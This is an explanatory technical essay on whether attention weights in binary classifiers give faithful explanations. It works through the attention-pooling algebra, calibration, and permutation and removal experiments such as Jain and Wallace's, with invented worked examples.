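# Are Attention Weights Reliable Explanations of Binary Classifier Decisions?

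## What attention weights are and what a reliable explanation requires

A binary classifier is a model that chooses between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or tissue images with and without cancer. Many binary classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the input a weight and then takes a weighted average of the parts. Because the weights normally add up to 1, people often read each one as that part's share of responsibility for the decision, and treat the word or image region with the largest weight as the reason for it.

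Researchers have argued over that reading since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace rejected it for most of the text classifiers they tried. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that those experiments did not settle the question. Jain and Madhyastha's study of a film recommender, *Model Explanations under Calibration* (2019), raised the possibility that attention weights are less reliable explanations where the classifier's predicted probabilities are too high.

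### From input to probability

The models in this dispute are small by current standards. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe the typical one as a text classifier with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, has many.

An encoder first turns each input $i$, say a word, into a vector $h_i$, which is just a list of numbers. A simple encoder handles each word on its own. The more common choice in this literature is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that runs through the text forwards and backwards, so that the vector for one word also carries information from its neighbours. An encoder of that sort is contextual. A small scoring network then gives each vector an attention score $e_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$:

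$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Training sets the numbers in $v$ and $W$. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes them sum to 1, so a word's weight can fall merely because another word scored higher.

Attention pooling then replaces the vectors with their weighted average, $h = \sum_i a_i h_i$. The output layer reduces that average to a single number, the logit $z = w \cdot h + b$. The logistic function turns the logit into the probability of class 1, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is above one half when the logit is positive.

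Here is an invented case, the three-word review "what a waste", with vectors of only two numbers:

| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 1) |
| a | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 0) |
| waste | 2.08 | 0.8 | (−3, 1) |

The weighted average is (−2.4, 0.9). If the output layer multiplies the first number by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 and adds the results, the logit is −3.15 and the probability that the review is positive is about 0.04. The classifier outputs "negative", with 80% of the attention on "waste".

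### Words, patches and films already watched

The inputs to a text classifier are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens per text varies widely across the datasets that Jain and Wallace used. A sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences, has 19 tokens on average, and a full film review from IMDb has 179. Hospital discharge summaries, from which a classifier has to recognise diabetes or the type of anaemia, contain around 2,000.

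Image classifiers use attention pooling most heavily in pathology. A tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, and marking it up region by region takes pathologists a lot of time. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, therefore cut each image into patches and trained on one label for the whole image, an arrangement called multiple instance learning. One of their datasets has 58 breast-tissue images of 896×768 pixels, each cut into 672 patches of 32×32. Another has patches of 27×27 pixels, each centred on a cell nucleus. They use the scoring formula above, with an optional extra gate. This method is still used. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, describe slides of hundreds to tens of thousands of patches, with an encoder that turns each patch into 1,024 numbers before the same softmax and weighted average.

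In a recommender, the inputs are items the user has already bought or watched. In *Deep Item-based Collaborative Filtering for Top-N Recommendation*, Xue, He and colleagues (2018) built DeepICF, the model that Jain and Madhyastha later examined. It estimates from a user's past items whether the user will interact with a target item. The model multiplies each past item's vector, number by number, with the target's vector. The attention version pools these products, so its weights depend on the target. For someone considering a phone cover, the phones they bought earlier should count for more than the cameras. The pooled vector then passes through several more network layers to produce the logit. Xue and colleagues trained the model as a binary classifier, using real interactions as positive cases. For each positive case, they sampled, by default, four items the user had not interacted with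 as negative cases.

Recommenders also tend to modify the softmax because some users have much longer histories than others. *NAIRS* (2019), which describes another attention-based recommender, reports that the ordinary softmax shrinks the weights in a long history so much that accuracy falls. Xue and colleagues address this by raising the denominator to a power β between 0 and 1. If the exponentials add up to $S$, the weights then add up to $S^{1-\beta}$ instead of 1. The ranking of items within one user's history stays the same, and dividing each weight by the total recovers the ordinary softmax weights, but the raw weights of different users can no longer be compared directly.

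### Weights presented as reasons

Attention weights for text are usually shown by highlighting words or sentences. In *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues (2020) reprint a five-sentence Yelp restaurant review in which the first and third sentences get the most weight, as do the words "delicious" and "amazing" within them. Jain and Wallace show a film review that their classifier gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The word "waste" is highlighted in "what a waste of time", and a reader would naturally conclude that it produced the classification.

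For images, the weights are shown as a heatmap. Ilse and colleagues rescale the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then multiply each patch by its rescaled weight. As a result, some patch is always at full brightness, even when the original weights are nearly equal. They report that the bright patches substantially match the cells that experts had labelled as the relevant type, and propose showing such regions to doctors alongside the diagnosis. More recently, *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) sets the attention heatmap of a lung cancer slide next to a pathologist's outline of the tumour.

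A recommender can put the same information into a sentence. Jain and Madhyastha insert the past film with the largest weight into a template: "You are recommended to watch #1525 because you watched #1254".

These displays take almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the weights anyway. But the model isn't trained to make the weights explain its decisions. Li and Su make this objection for pathology, where training tunes attention only to get the slide's label right and people afterwards reuse the weights as evidence. A paper on detecting fake speech, *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), describes the problem more precisely. Attention weights determine how information is mixed into the pooled vector, but how much each source contributes to the decision depends on what the layers after pooling do with that mixture.

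### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that are easily confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A reliable explanation of a decision has to be faithful, however plausible it is. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents that reasoning, it may be the worst possible outcome.

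They also invent a case that separates the two properties completely. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, but the highlights would not show what the classifier used. Better user performance therefore does not establish faithfulness. Neither does agreement with human annotation, since people mark what a model *should* rely on. By this standard, the match between heatmaps and expert labels in pathology is evidence of plausibility. It may be useful, for instance to someone who wants help finding the tumour, but it does not show whether the classifier's output depends on those patches.

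Conversely, an attention weight can look wrong to a human reader and still be faithful. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, an overview of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues describe text classifiers that put a lot of attention on punctuation. *CAR-MIL* (2026) warns that pathology models may attend to regions that only happen to correlate with the label. If the classifier does base its output on the punctuation or the irrelevant region, a weight that points there is faithful and exposes a fault in the classifier.

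Looking at the weights cannot separate these cases. To do that, someone has to change part of the model or its input and see how the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if removing the components it marks as important harms performance in proportion. Some developers who offer attention as an explanation now include a check of this kind. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), whose model predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, deletes the sentences with the most attention and records how the predictions change.

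Such a check rarely gives a clear yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the explanation fails, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method. They call for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

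### Calibration

A classifier's probability is also an estimate of how often it will be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if a fraction $c$ of its predictions made with confidence $c$ are correct. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts, so it equals $p$ when the model predicts class 1 and $1-p$ when it predicts class 0.

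A calibrated classifier gets 80 of 100 predictions right when it makes them at 80% confidence. If only 65 are right, the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and this group would appear at (0.80, 0.65), below the diagonal where a calibrated classifier would lie.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

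$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If we add 300 predictions at 60% confidence to the 100 above, and 180 of the new ones are right, the new group has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE is then 100/400 × 0.15, or 3.75%. The ECE can therefore be low even when a minority of predictions is badly calibrated, which matters if those are the ones somebody wants explained.

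Guo and colleagues found expected calibration errors of mostly 4 to 10% across image and text datasets, with the networks usually overconfident. They suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common. It divides every logit by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data, so the probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a logit of magnitude 1.39, and 65% to 0.62, so $T$ = 2.24 would correct the group of 100 exactly. The same $T$ would lower the other 300 predictions from 60% to about 55%, which is too low, so the fitted value has to be a compromise. The compromise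 works well in practice. On the two-class version of SST, Guo and colleagues reduced a sentiment classifier's ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%.

Dividing the logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so the chosen class stays the same. The attention weights also stay the same because the division happens after pooling.

### Measures of agreement and change

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is one of three statistics that recur in the experiments. It compares two orderings of the same inputs, for example by attention weight and by effect on the output. τ is the number of input pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orderings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and 0 means no correspondence. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the orderings agree on 70% of pairs. Jain and Wallace concede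 that the many words that hardly matter in a long text can lower τ, because their order is more or less arbitrary.

Total variation distance measures how much the output changes. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which for two classes equals the absolute change in $p$. It doesn't show whether the decision flips. A change in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a distance of 0.39 without changing the decision, while a change from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the decision but gives a distance of only 0.04.

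Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. With $m$ as the average of the two sets $a$ and $a'$,

$$\text{JSD}(a, a') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a'_i \ln\frac{a'_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they put their weight on entirely different inputs. In the three-word review, swapping the weights of "waste" (0.8) and "what" (0.1) gives a divergence of 0.31.

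These tools make it possible to test for which models and data attention weights rank the inputs by their effect on the decision, and whether calibration changes the answer. Requiring only a ranking is a lenient standard, since an input with a weight of 0.8 need not account for 80% of the effect. Experimenters have defined "effect" in two main ways. Permutation tests shuffle the weights among the inputs and removal tests delete or mask the inputs themselves, and both then measure the change in output. The two can disagree when the encoder is contextual, because a word whose weight is set to zero still affects its neighbours' vectors, while deleting the word removes that influence.

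## Theory: when a weight matches an input's effect on the decision

For a classifier with one attention pooling and a linear output, a few lines of algebra give the exact part that each input plays in the logit. The logit is $z = w \cdot h + b$ and the pooled vector is $h = \sum_i a_i h_i$. Because the weights sum to 1, the constant $b$ equals $\sum_i a_i b$ and can go inside the sum:

$$z = \sum_i a_i (w \cdot h_i + b) = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$$

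Here $s_i$ is the input score, the logit the classifier would give if all the attention went to input $i$. In the earlier example, "what a waste", the input scores are 0.5 for "what", 0 for "a" and −4 for "waste". Multiplying these by their attention weights (0.1, 0.1 and 0.8) and adding the results gives a logit of −3.15, as before. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) use this decomposition in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* to study how attention develops during training.

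An input contributes $a_i s_i$ to the logit, where $a_i$ is its attention weight and $s_i$ is its score. The weight is never negative, so whether the input pushes towards or away from the predicted class depends on the score, which highlighted text and heatmaps leave out. Computing the score takes one extra dot product per input.

### What removing an input changes

Removing an input does not simply subtract its contribution, because the softmax shares out the freed attention among the inputs that remain. Suppose that deleting input $i$ leaves the other inputs' vectors and attention scores as they were. Each remaining weight $a_j$ then grows to $a_j/(1-a_i)$, and the new logit is $z_{-i} = (z - a_i s_i)/(1-a_i)$. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two logits:

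$$z - z_{-i} = \frac{a_i (s_i - z)}{1 - a_i} = a_i (s_i - z_{-i})$$

In the last form, the effect equals the weight times the difference between the input's own score and the logit that the other inputs produce without it. A positive effect means the input raised the logit.

Take an invented review, "overlong but superb", with these weights and scores:

| Word | Weight | Input score | Contribution | Logit without the word | Effect of removal |
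|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| superb | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 1.02 |
| overlong | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 | 1.13 | −0.51 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.62, so the classifier outputs "positive" with a probability of 0.65. Deleting "but", the word with the largest weight, raises the logit to 1.25 and the probability to 0.78, which makes the classifier more confident in the same decision. The largest weight therefore doesn't identify the reason for the decision. Only deleting "superb" flips the decision, lowering the logit to −0.40. "Overlong" has a sixth of the weight of "but", yet its contribution is more than three times as large in magnitude.

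The word "but" makes a small positive contribution, yet it lowers the logit because its score is only 0.2 and it gets 60% of the attention, which would otherwise go to words with a combined logit of 1.25. Whether "but" supports the decision therefore depends on what replaces it. The choice of measure also changes the ranking by size of effect. Kendall's τ between that ranking and the ranking by weight is 0.33 for removal and −0.33 for contribution. All these effects are in logits, and saturation can shrink them when they are converted to changes in probability. This matters most in the recommender experiments.

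### Many weightings, one output

Now keep the input scores fixed and look for other weights that give the same logit. The $n$ new weights have to satisfy only two equations:

$$\sum_i a'_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i a'_i s_i = z$$

That leaves $n - 2$ free dimensions, unless all the scores are equal, in which case every weighting gives the same logit and $n - 1$ dimensions are free. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so they can always change slightly along any free dimension without becoming negative. The average IMDb review has 179 words, which leaves 177 free dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point informally when they observe that a binary classifier for these reviews combines 179 numbers into one.

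For "overlong but superb", the attention weights can vary along one dimension without changing the logit. In the order of the table, all weights of the form $(0.6 + 5t,\ 0.3 - 3t,\ 0.1 - 2t)$ give a logit of 0.62, as long as $t$ lies between −0.12 and 0.05. "But" has 85% of the attention and "overlong" has none when $t$ is 0.05, while "superb" has 66%, "overlong" 34% and "but" none when $t$ is −0.12. When $t$ is −0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which are the original three in a different order, so a permutation test that drew this order would find no change in the logit.

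Requiring the whole pooled vector, not just the logit, to stay the same reduces the freedom to change the weights but often doesn't remove it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) defines attention weights as identifiable if no other weights give the same output from the attention mechanism. The number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting that output is the number of inputs minus the rank of the matrix that holds the input vectors. With 179 words and vectors of 64 numbers, there are at least 115 such directions, or 114 if the weights must still sum to 1. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) compares raw weights with "effective attention", which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. Most of the raw attention to the token that separates two passages belonged to that part.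 According to *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), the corrected values are no longer a probability distribution, so they can't be read as shares.

A different weighting describes a different computation, even when the output is the same, so the existence of alternative weights is weaker evidence against attention as explanation than Jain and Wallace took it to be. Weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same output as the original weights, but the output would respond differently to changes in the text. Deleting "superb" would lower the logit to −2.95 instead of −0.40, and deleting "overlong" would raise it to 2.60 instead of 1.13. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a trained component computes the weights, so alternatives picked separately for each review need not correspond to any parameters that could produce such weights across a whole dataset. They defend attention as *an* explanation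 of the output, not as the only one.

The counting argument does establish that the weights and the output together are not enough to recover the contributions. It also means that an unchanged output is hard to interpret. Swapping the weights of inputs $i$ and $j$ changes the logit by $(a_i - a_j)(s_j - s_i)$, which is small when the two scores are similar. A shuffle can therefore leave the output nearly unchanged either because the scores are similar or because large changes cancel, as in "overlong but superb".

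### When a larger weight means a larger effect

The removal formula also gives a condition for weights to rank the inputs correctly when the classifier has one attention pooling followed by a linear output and each vector carries information only about its own input. The ranking is correct if every input's gap $|s_i - z_{-i}|$ is at least as large as that of any input with a smaller weight. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a big enough difference in weight can outweigh a difference in gap. With just two inputs, the gaps are always equal, so the weights always give the right order.

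"What a waste" meets the condition. The gap is 4.25 for "waste", 4.06 for "what" and 3.5 for "a", and deleting "waste" moves the logit by 3.4, far more than deleting either of the other words. In "overlong but superb", the larger a word's weight, the smaller its gap. The gaps are 1.05 for "but", 3.4 for "superb" and 5.13 for "overlong". The input with the largest weight is also a reason *for* the decision only if its score is further in the decision's direction than the logit that the other inputs produce.

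Training encourages this, though the architecture doesn't enforce it. The logit changes with the attention score $e_i$ at the rate $a_i(s_i - z)$. Gradient descent on a training example therefore raises the attention scores of inputs that favour the correct label more strongly than the current logit does, and lowers the others. An input's own score $s_i$ has to become distinctive before its attention weight can grow, and Snell and colleagues describe training as roughly these two stages. In their IMDb classifier, the most attended position was among the top 5% of positions by score for the correct label in 60% of reviews, where chance would give 5%. When they took the scores from a separate classifier trained with all attention weights held equal, the figure was still 53%. On the short sentences of SST it was only 25%, against 8% by chance.

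*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a binary classifier that gives each word the same vector in every context. After one training step, each word's vector has moved along the output direction in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. If training the attention then settles on a fixed direction, the largest weights go to words that occur with only one label. The proof also assumes that every text contains exactly one such word and that all other words are equally common under both labels. Even then, some irrelevant words may share the top weight unless the data satisfy a further condition. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) reaches a similar result for an artificial task with a planted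 signal, where two training steps align attention with the signal if there are many examples.

Wu and colleagues saw much the same pattern in IMDb and Yelp reviews, even though real reviews break the assumption of one relevant word per text. A word's input score reflected both how strongly it leans towards positive or negative reviews and the direction of that leaning (its polarity), while its attention score reflected only the strength. Since a word in their one-layer model has the same attention score in every text, a strongly negative word also draws attention in a positive review, where it works against the decision. Training can therefore make attention a decent guide to which words carry sentiment, but not to which of them support the output. Researchers have tested for polarity directly in image classifiers.

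### Contextual encoders and non-linear outputs

If the encoder is contextual, $s_i$ is the score of a position, and the information at that position may come from elsewhere in the input. Snell and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which each input was a sequence of 40 numbers between 1 and 40, labeled positive if it contained the number 1. They trained an LSTM classifier with equal attention weights throughout. Early in training, the position of the 1 had the highest score. After long training, the last position had by far the highest score, followed by the position just after the 1, while the position of the 1 itself was about average. Highlighting the highest-scoring position would then correctly identify the vector that matters most, but not the input that determines the label.

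The removal formula also fails here, because deleting the 1 would change the vectors at other positions. Experiments that change the weights have measured how much real text classifiers move information around in this way.

If the output layers are non-linear, the logit can't be decomposed into a weighted sum of input scores. This is the case for DeepICF, the film recommender, which passes its pooled vector through several further layers. Suppose that two inputs have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and that the output layers compute $z = 10\min(h_1, h_2) - 2$, which a small network can do. Full attention to either input gives a logit of −2. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a logit of 1, whereas a weighted sum of the two scores would still be −2. Deleting either input lowers the logit to −2, so the positive decision depends on having both, and they matter equally despite their unequal weights.

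In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) start from the rate at which the logit changes with the attention weight, a general substitute for the input score. In the linear classifier, this rate is exactly $s_i$. In other classifiers, multiplying the rate by the weight gives only a local approximation of the input's effect. In the example with the minimum, the logit responds only to the smaller of the two numbers, so the method would give all the credit to the input with a weight of 0.3.

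Binary classifiers with a linear output avoid one further problem. Snell and colleagues show that with three or more classes, the best possible attention can ignore the input that most favours the correct class. In their example, one input alone would give each of three classes a probability of a third. Two other inputs each rule out a different wrong class but strongly favour the remaining wrong one, so either alone would give the correct class a probability of less than 1%. Averaging those two inputs raises it to about 86%.

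### Comparison with gradients and LIME

Instead of using attention weights, researchers can apply a separate explanation method to the trained classifier. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what two such methods compute for a binary text classifier with one attention layer, several parallel attention mechanisms (heads) and a linear output.

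One of the two is the gradient, which measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in the vector $x_i$ that represents word $i$ before attention. For a single head, and in the notation used so far, their theorem reads:

$$\nabla_{x_i} z = a_i \left[ \nabla_{x_i} s_i + (s_i - z)\, \nabla_{x_i} e_i \right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the change in the word's own score. The second covers the change in its share of attention, which matters only to the extent that the word's score differs from the logit. Since the weight multiplies both terms, gradients and attention weights tend to correlate in such a shallow model, but Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper ones. Because the sum in brackets can be negative, methods that keep the gradient's sign can mark a word as evidence against the decision, which attention weights cannot do.

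The other method, LIME, makes many copies of the text, replaces a random set of words in each copy with a placeholder, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The coefficient of a word in that linear model is its explanation. For long texts in which no word repeats, the theorem gives the coefficient of word $i$ in a one-head classifier as approximately

$$\beta_i \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_i s_i - \tilde a_i \tilde s_i\right)$$

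where $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde s_i$ are the weight and score that the placeholder would have in the same position. So LIME recovers the contribution, compared with what the placeholder would have contributed. If a word's score is zero, its attention weight drops out of the first term however large it is. The result also shows that LIME depends on the choice of placeholder, much as removal depends on which other inputs take over the freed attention.

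Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can provide more useful insight than attention weights. Their theorems show that attention omits a factor that the other two include, but not how often this changes the ranking in practice. The theorems also cover only one layer without any further non-linearity. The paper includes a small check on a deeper model, an IMDb classifier with six layers of six heads each. For one negative review, the correlation between the LIME coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42. Using the coefficients' absolute values raised it to 0.67. This is consistent with attention following the size of an effect better than its direction, but the result comes from a single review.

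### Correcting for the length of the vectors

Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales partly corrects for the missing factor. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this for transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Each transformer head computes a weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$ of transformed input vectors. Instead of the weight $\alpha_j$, they measure the norm $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector that enters the sum.

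Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a widely used transformer for text, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by a modest amount, about 22% around its average. BERT puts a lot of attention on the token that separates two passages, and earlier researchers had been puzzled that changing this attention hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are large. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, was −0.69 for the separator but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no smaller.

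In the pooling classifier, $w \cdot h_i$ is the length of $h_i$ times the length of $w$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The norm correction accounts for the length of $h_i$ but not the cosine, so a long vector that doesn't affect the decision would still count as important, and a vector that opposes the decision would look like one that supports it.

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) multiplies the attention weight by the vector's length relative to that of the attention layer's output, and by the cosine of the angle between the vector and that output. The results sum to 1 and can be negative. In removal tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this measure was better than the norm correction at identifying the tokens that mattered, and raw attention weights were the worst. However, the cosine measures alignment with the output of one layer,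 and a token can reinforce that output whichever way the output pushes the final decision. For a binary classifier with one pooling step, the relevant direction is $w$, and using the cosine with $w$ instead gives $a_i s_i$ again, up to the constant.

### Several heads and layers

With several heads, each input has a weight and a score in each head, and averaging the weights can hide differences in how much the inputs contribute to the logit. Suppose one head gives inputs A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an average weight of 0.5. If both inputs have a score of 0.1 in the first head and 2 in the second, and the classifier averages the heads, A contributes 0.145 to the logit and B contributes 0.905. Taking the largest weight across heads would also rank them equally.

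Layers add the problem of the contextual encoder again, since the attention in an upper layer goes to vectors that lower layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the mixture back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$, whose rows contain the weights that each position gives to the others. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so each position keeps part of its old content. Rollout represents this by giving half the weight to the position itself, and then multiplies the layers together:

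$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, take two positions and two layers. In the top layer, position 1 gives weights of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to position 2, which become 0.9 and 0.1 after the adjustment. Suppose that the adjusted weights in the layer below are 0.6 and 0.4 for position 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 for position 2. The share of the first word at the top of position 1 is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the share of the second word is 0.44. The top layer's raw weights had suggested 0.8 and 0.2.

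Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a binary task, predicting whether the missing verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between this effect and the final layer's attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller when they compared attention with gradients instead, from 0.46 to 0.54 on the same task. For 100 sentiment examples from SST, using a smaller version of BERT, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

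Attention flow, a variant from the same paper, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that can flow from each word to the output position. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, which raw attention weights cannot be. An input's Shapley value is the average value it adds over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. However, these Shapley values divide up the flow of attention rather than the logit.

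Rollout has the same limitation. It combines only attention weights, and leaves out the transformed vectors, normalisation and non-linear layers between attention steps. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, therefore use it only to diagnose how attention spreads information. They also show that when the product of the layers mixes positions strongly enough, all its rows become nearly identical. Each word's share is then almost the same whichever position the classifier uses for its decision. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, this convergence grew stronger with depth.

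Rollout also doesn't show whether an input pushes the decision toward yes or no. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout estimates how much each image patch feeds into the classifier, regardless of which class has the highest logit. In a binary classifier, the same heatmap would therefore have to explain both a yes and a no.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through both the attention and the non-linear layers. The total stays the same at every layer, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts with attention maps. LRP still needs a rule for handling the attention weights, which themselves depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP's results with the effect of removing one input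 at a time. Of the changes tested, the one that brought the two closest was holding the attention weights constant in the middle and late layers and passing relevance only through the vectors they scale.

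## Experiments that change the weights of text classifiers

Algebra cannot show how often a trained classifier's attention weights mislead people. One way to find out is to change the weights, keep the classifier's vectors fixed, and see whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace did this for seven binary text tasks: sentiment in SST and IMDb, the clinical tasks diabetes and anaemia, world versus business news in AG News, baseball versus hockey posts in 20 Newsgroups, and whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug. Their main classifier had a bidirectional LSTM encoder, one attention pooling layer and a linear output.

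### Shuffling the weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace first ran the classifier normally to get a vector and an attention weight for each word and a probability for the text. They then randomly reassigned the weights among the words and recomputed the probability from the unchanged vectors. They did this 100 times per text, recorded the median change in probability, and plotted it against the text's largest weight. If a word with most of the attention is the reason for the decision, giving its weight to another word should change the probability a lot.

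"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether a classifier's output changes when its attention weights are randomly shuffled among the words of a text. For many texts, the output changed very little even though one word had originally received a large attention weight. For example, the classifier gave a movie review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

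Averaged over all possible shuffles, each of the $n$ words gets a weight of $1/n$, so the average shuffled logit is the plain mean of the input scores. The test therefore compares the learned weights with roughly equal ones in an otherwise unchanged classifier. When most of 100 random shuffles leave the output unchanged, chance cancellation is unlikely to be the cause. Either the heavily weighted words have scores close to the average, or the probability is too near 0 or 1 to change much. The second possibility is a concern because Jain and Wallace measured changes in probability. Raising the logit by 0.48 moves a probability of 0.01 only to 0.016, but would move a probability of 0.5 to 0.62.

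The diabetes summaries were an exception. Shuffling caused large changes only when the classifier had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are almost certain signs of the disease, and that the prediction drops when those words get too little attention.

Suppose that a 2,000-word summary contains one such sign, with an input score of 10 and half of the attention, and that every other word has an input score of −2. The logit is then 4, and the probability of diabetes is 0.98. Shuffling the attention weights almost always gives the sign a tiny weight, which lowers the logit to about −2 and the probability to about 0.12. In a summary without the sign, every word has a score of −2, so shuffling doesn't change the logit or the probability.

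A heatmap doesn't show this difference between the two classes. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a summary with no evidence of diabetes still has highlighted words. The classifier answers "no" because signs of diabetes are missing, but the heatmap can only highlight words that are in the summary.

### Searching for a different weighting

Jain and Wallace also searched deliberately for weights as far as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction. For each text, they looked for weights $a'$ that solve

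$$\max_{a'} \ \text{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p' - p| \le 0.01$$

where $p'$ is the probability under the new weights. In practice they searched for several alternatives at once, rewarded them for differing from each other as well, and kept the most distant one within the limit. For the invented review "overlong but superb", the search would take all the attention away from "but", which had 60% of it, and give 66% to "superb" and 34% to "overlong". The divergence is 0.28. Longer texts leave more room.

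Many texts came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. In the review about a waste of time, moving attention from "waste" to "was" left the probability at 0.01. In Jain and Wallace's examples from other datasets, the alternative attention weights changed the output by 0.001 for a post about baseball, 0.002 for a tweet about drugs, 0.004 for a review that begins "fantastic movie", 0.005 for an SST sentence and 0.006 for a story about two carmakers. Texts with a dominant word were only slightly harder to manipulate than the rest. The Diabetes dataset was again the exception, with low divergences for positive predictions and high ones for negative.

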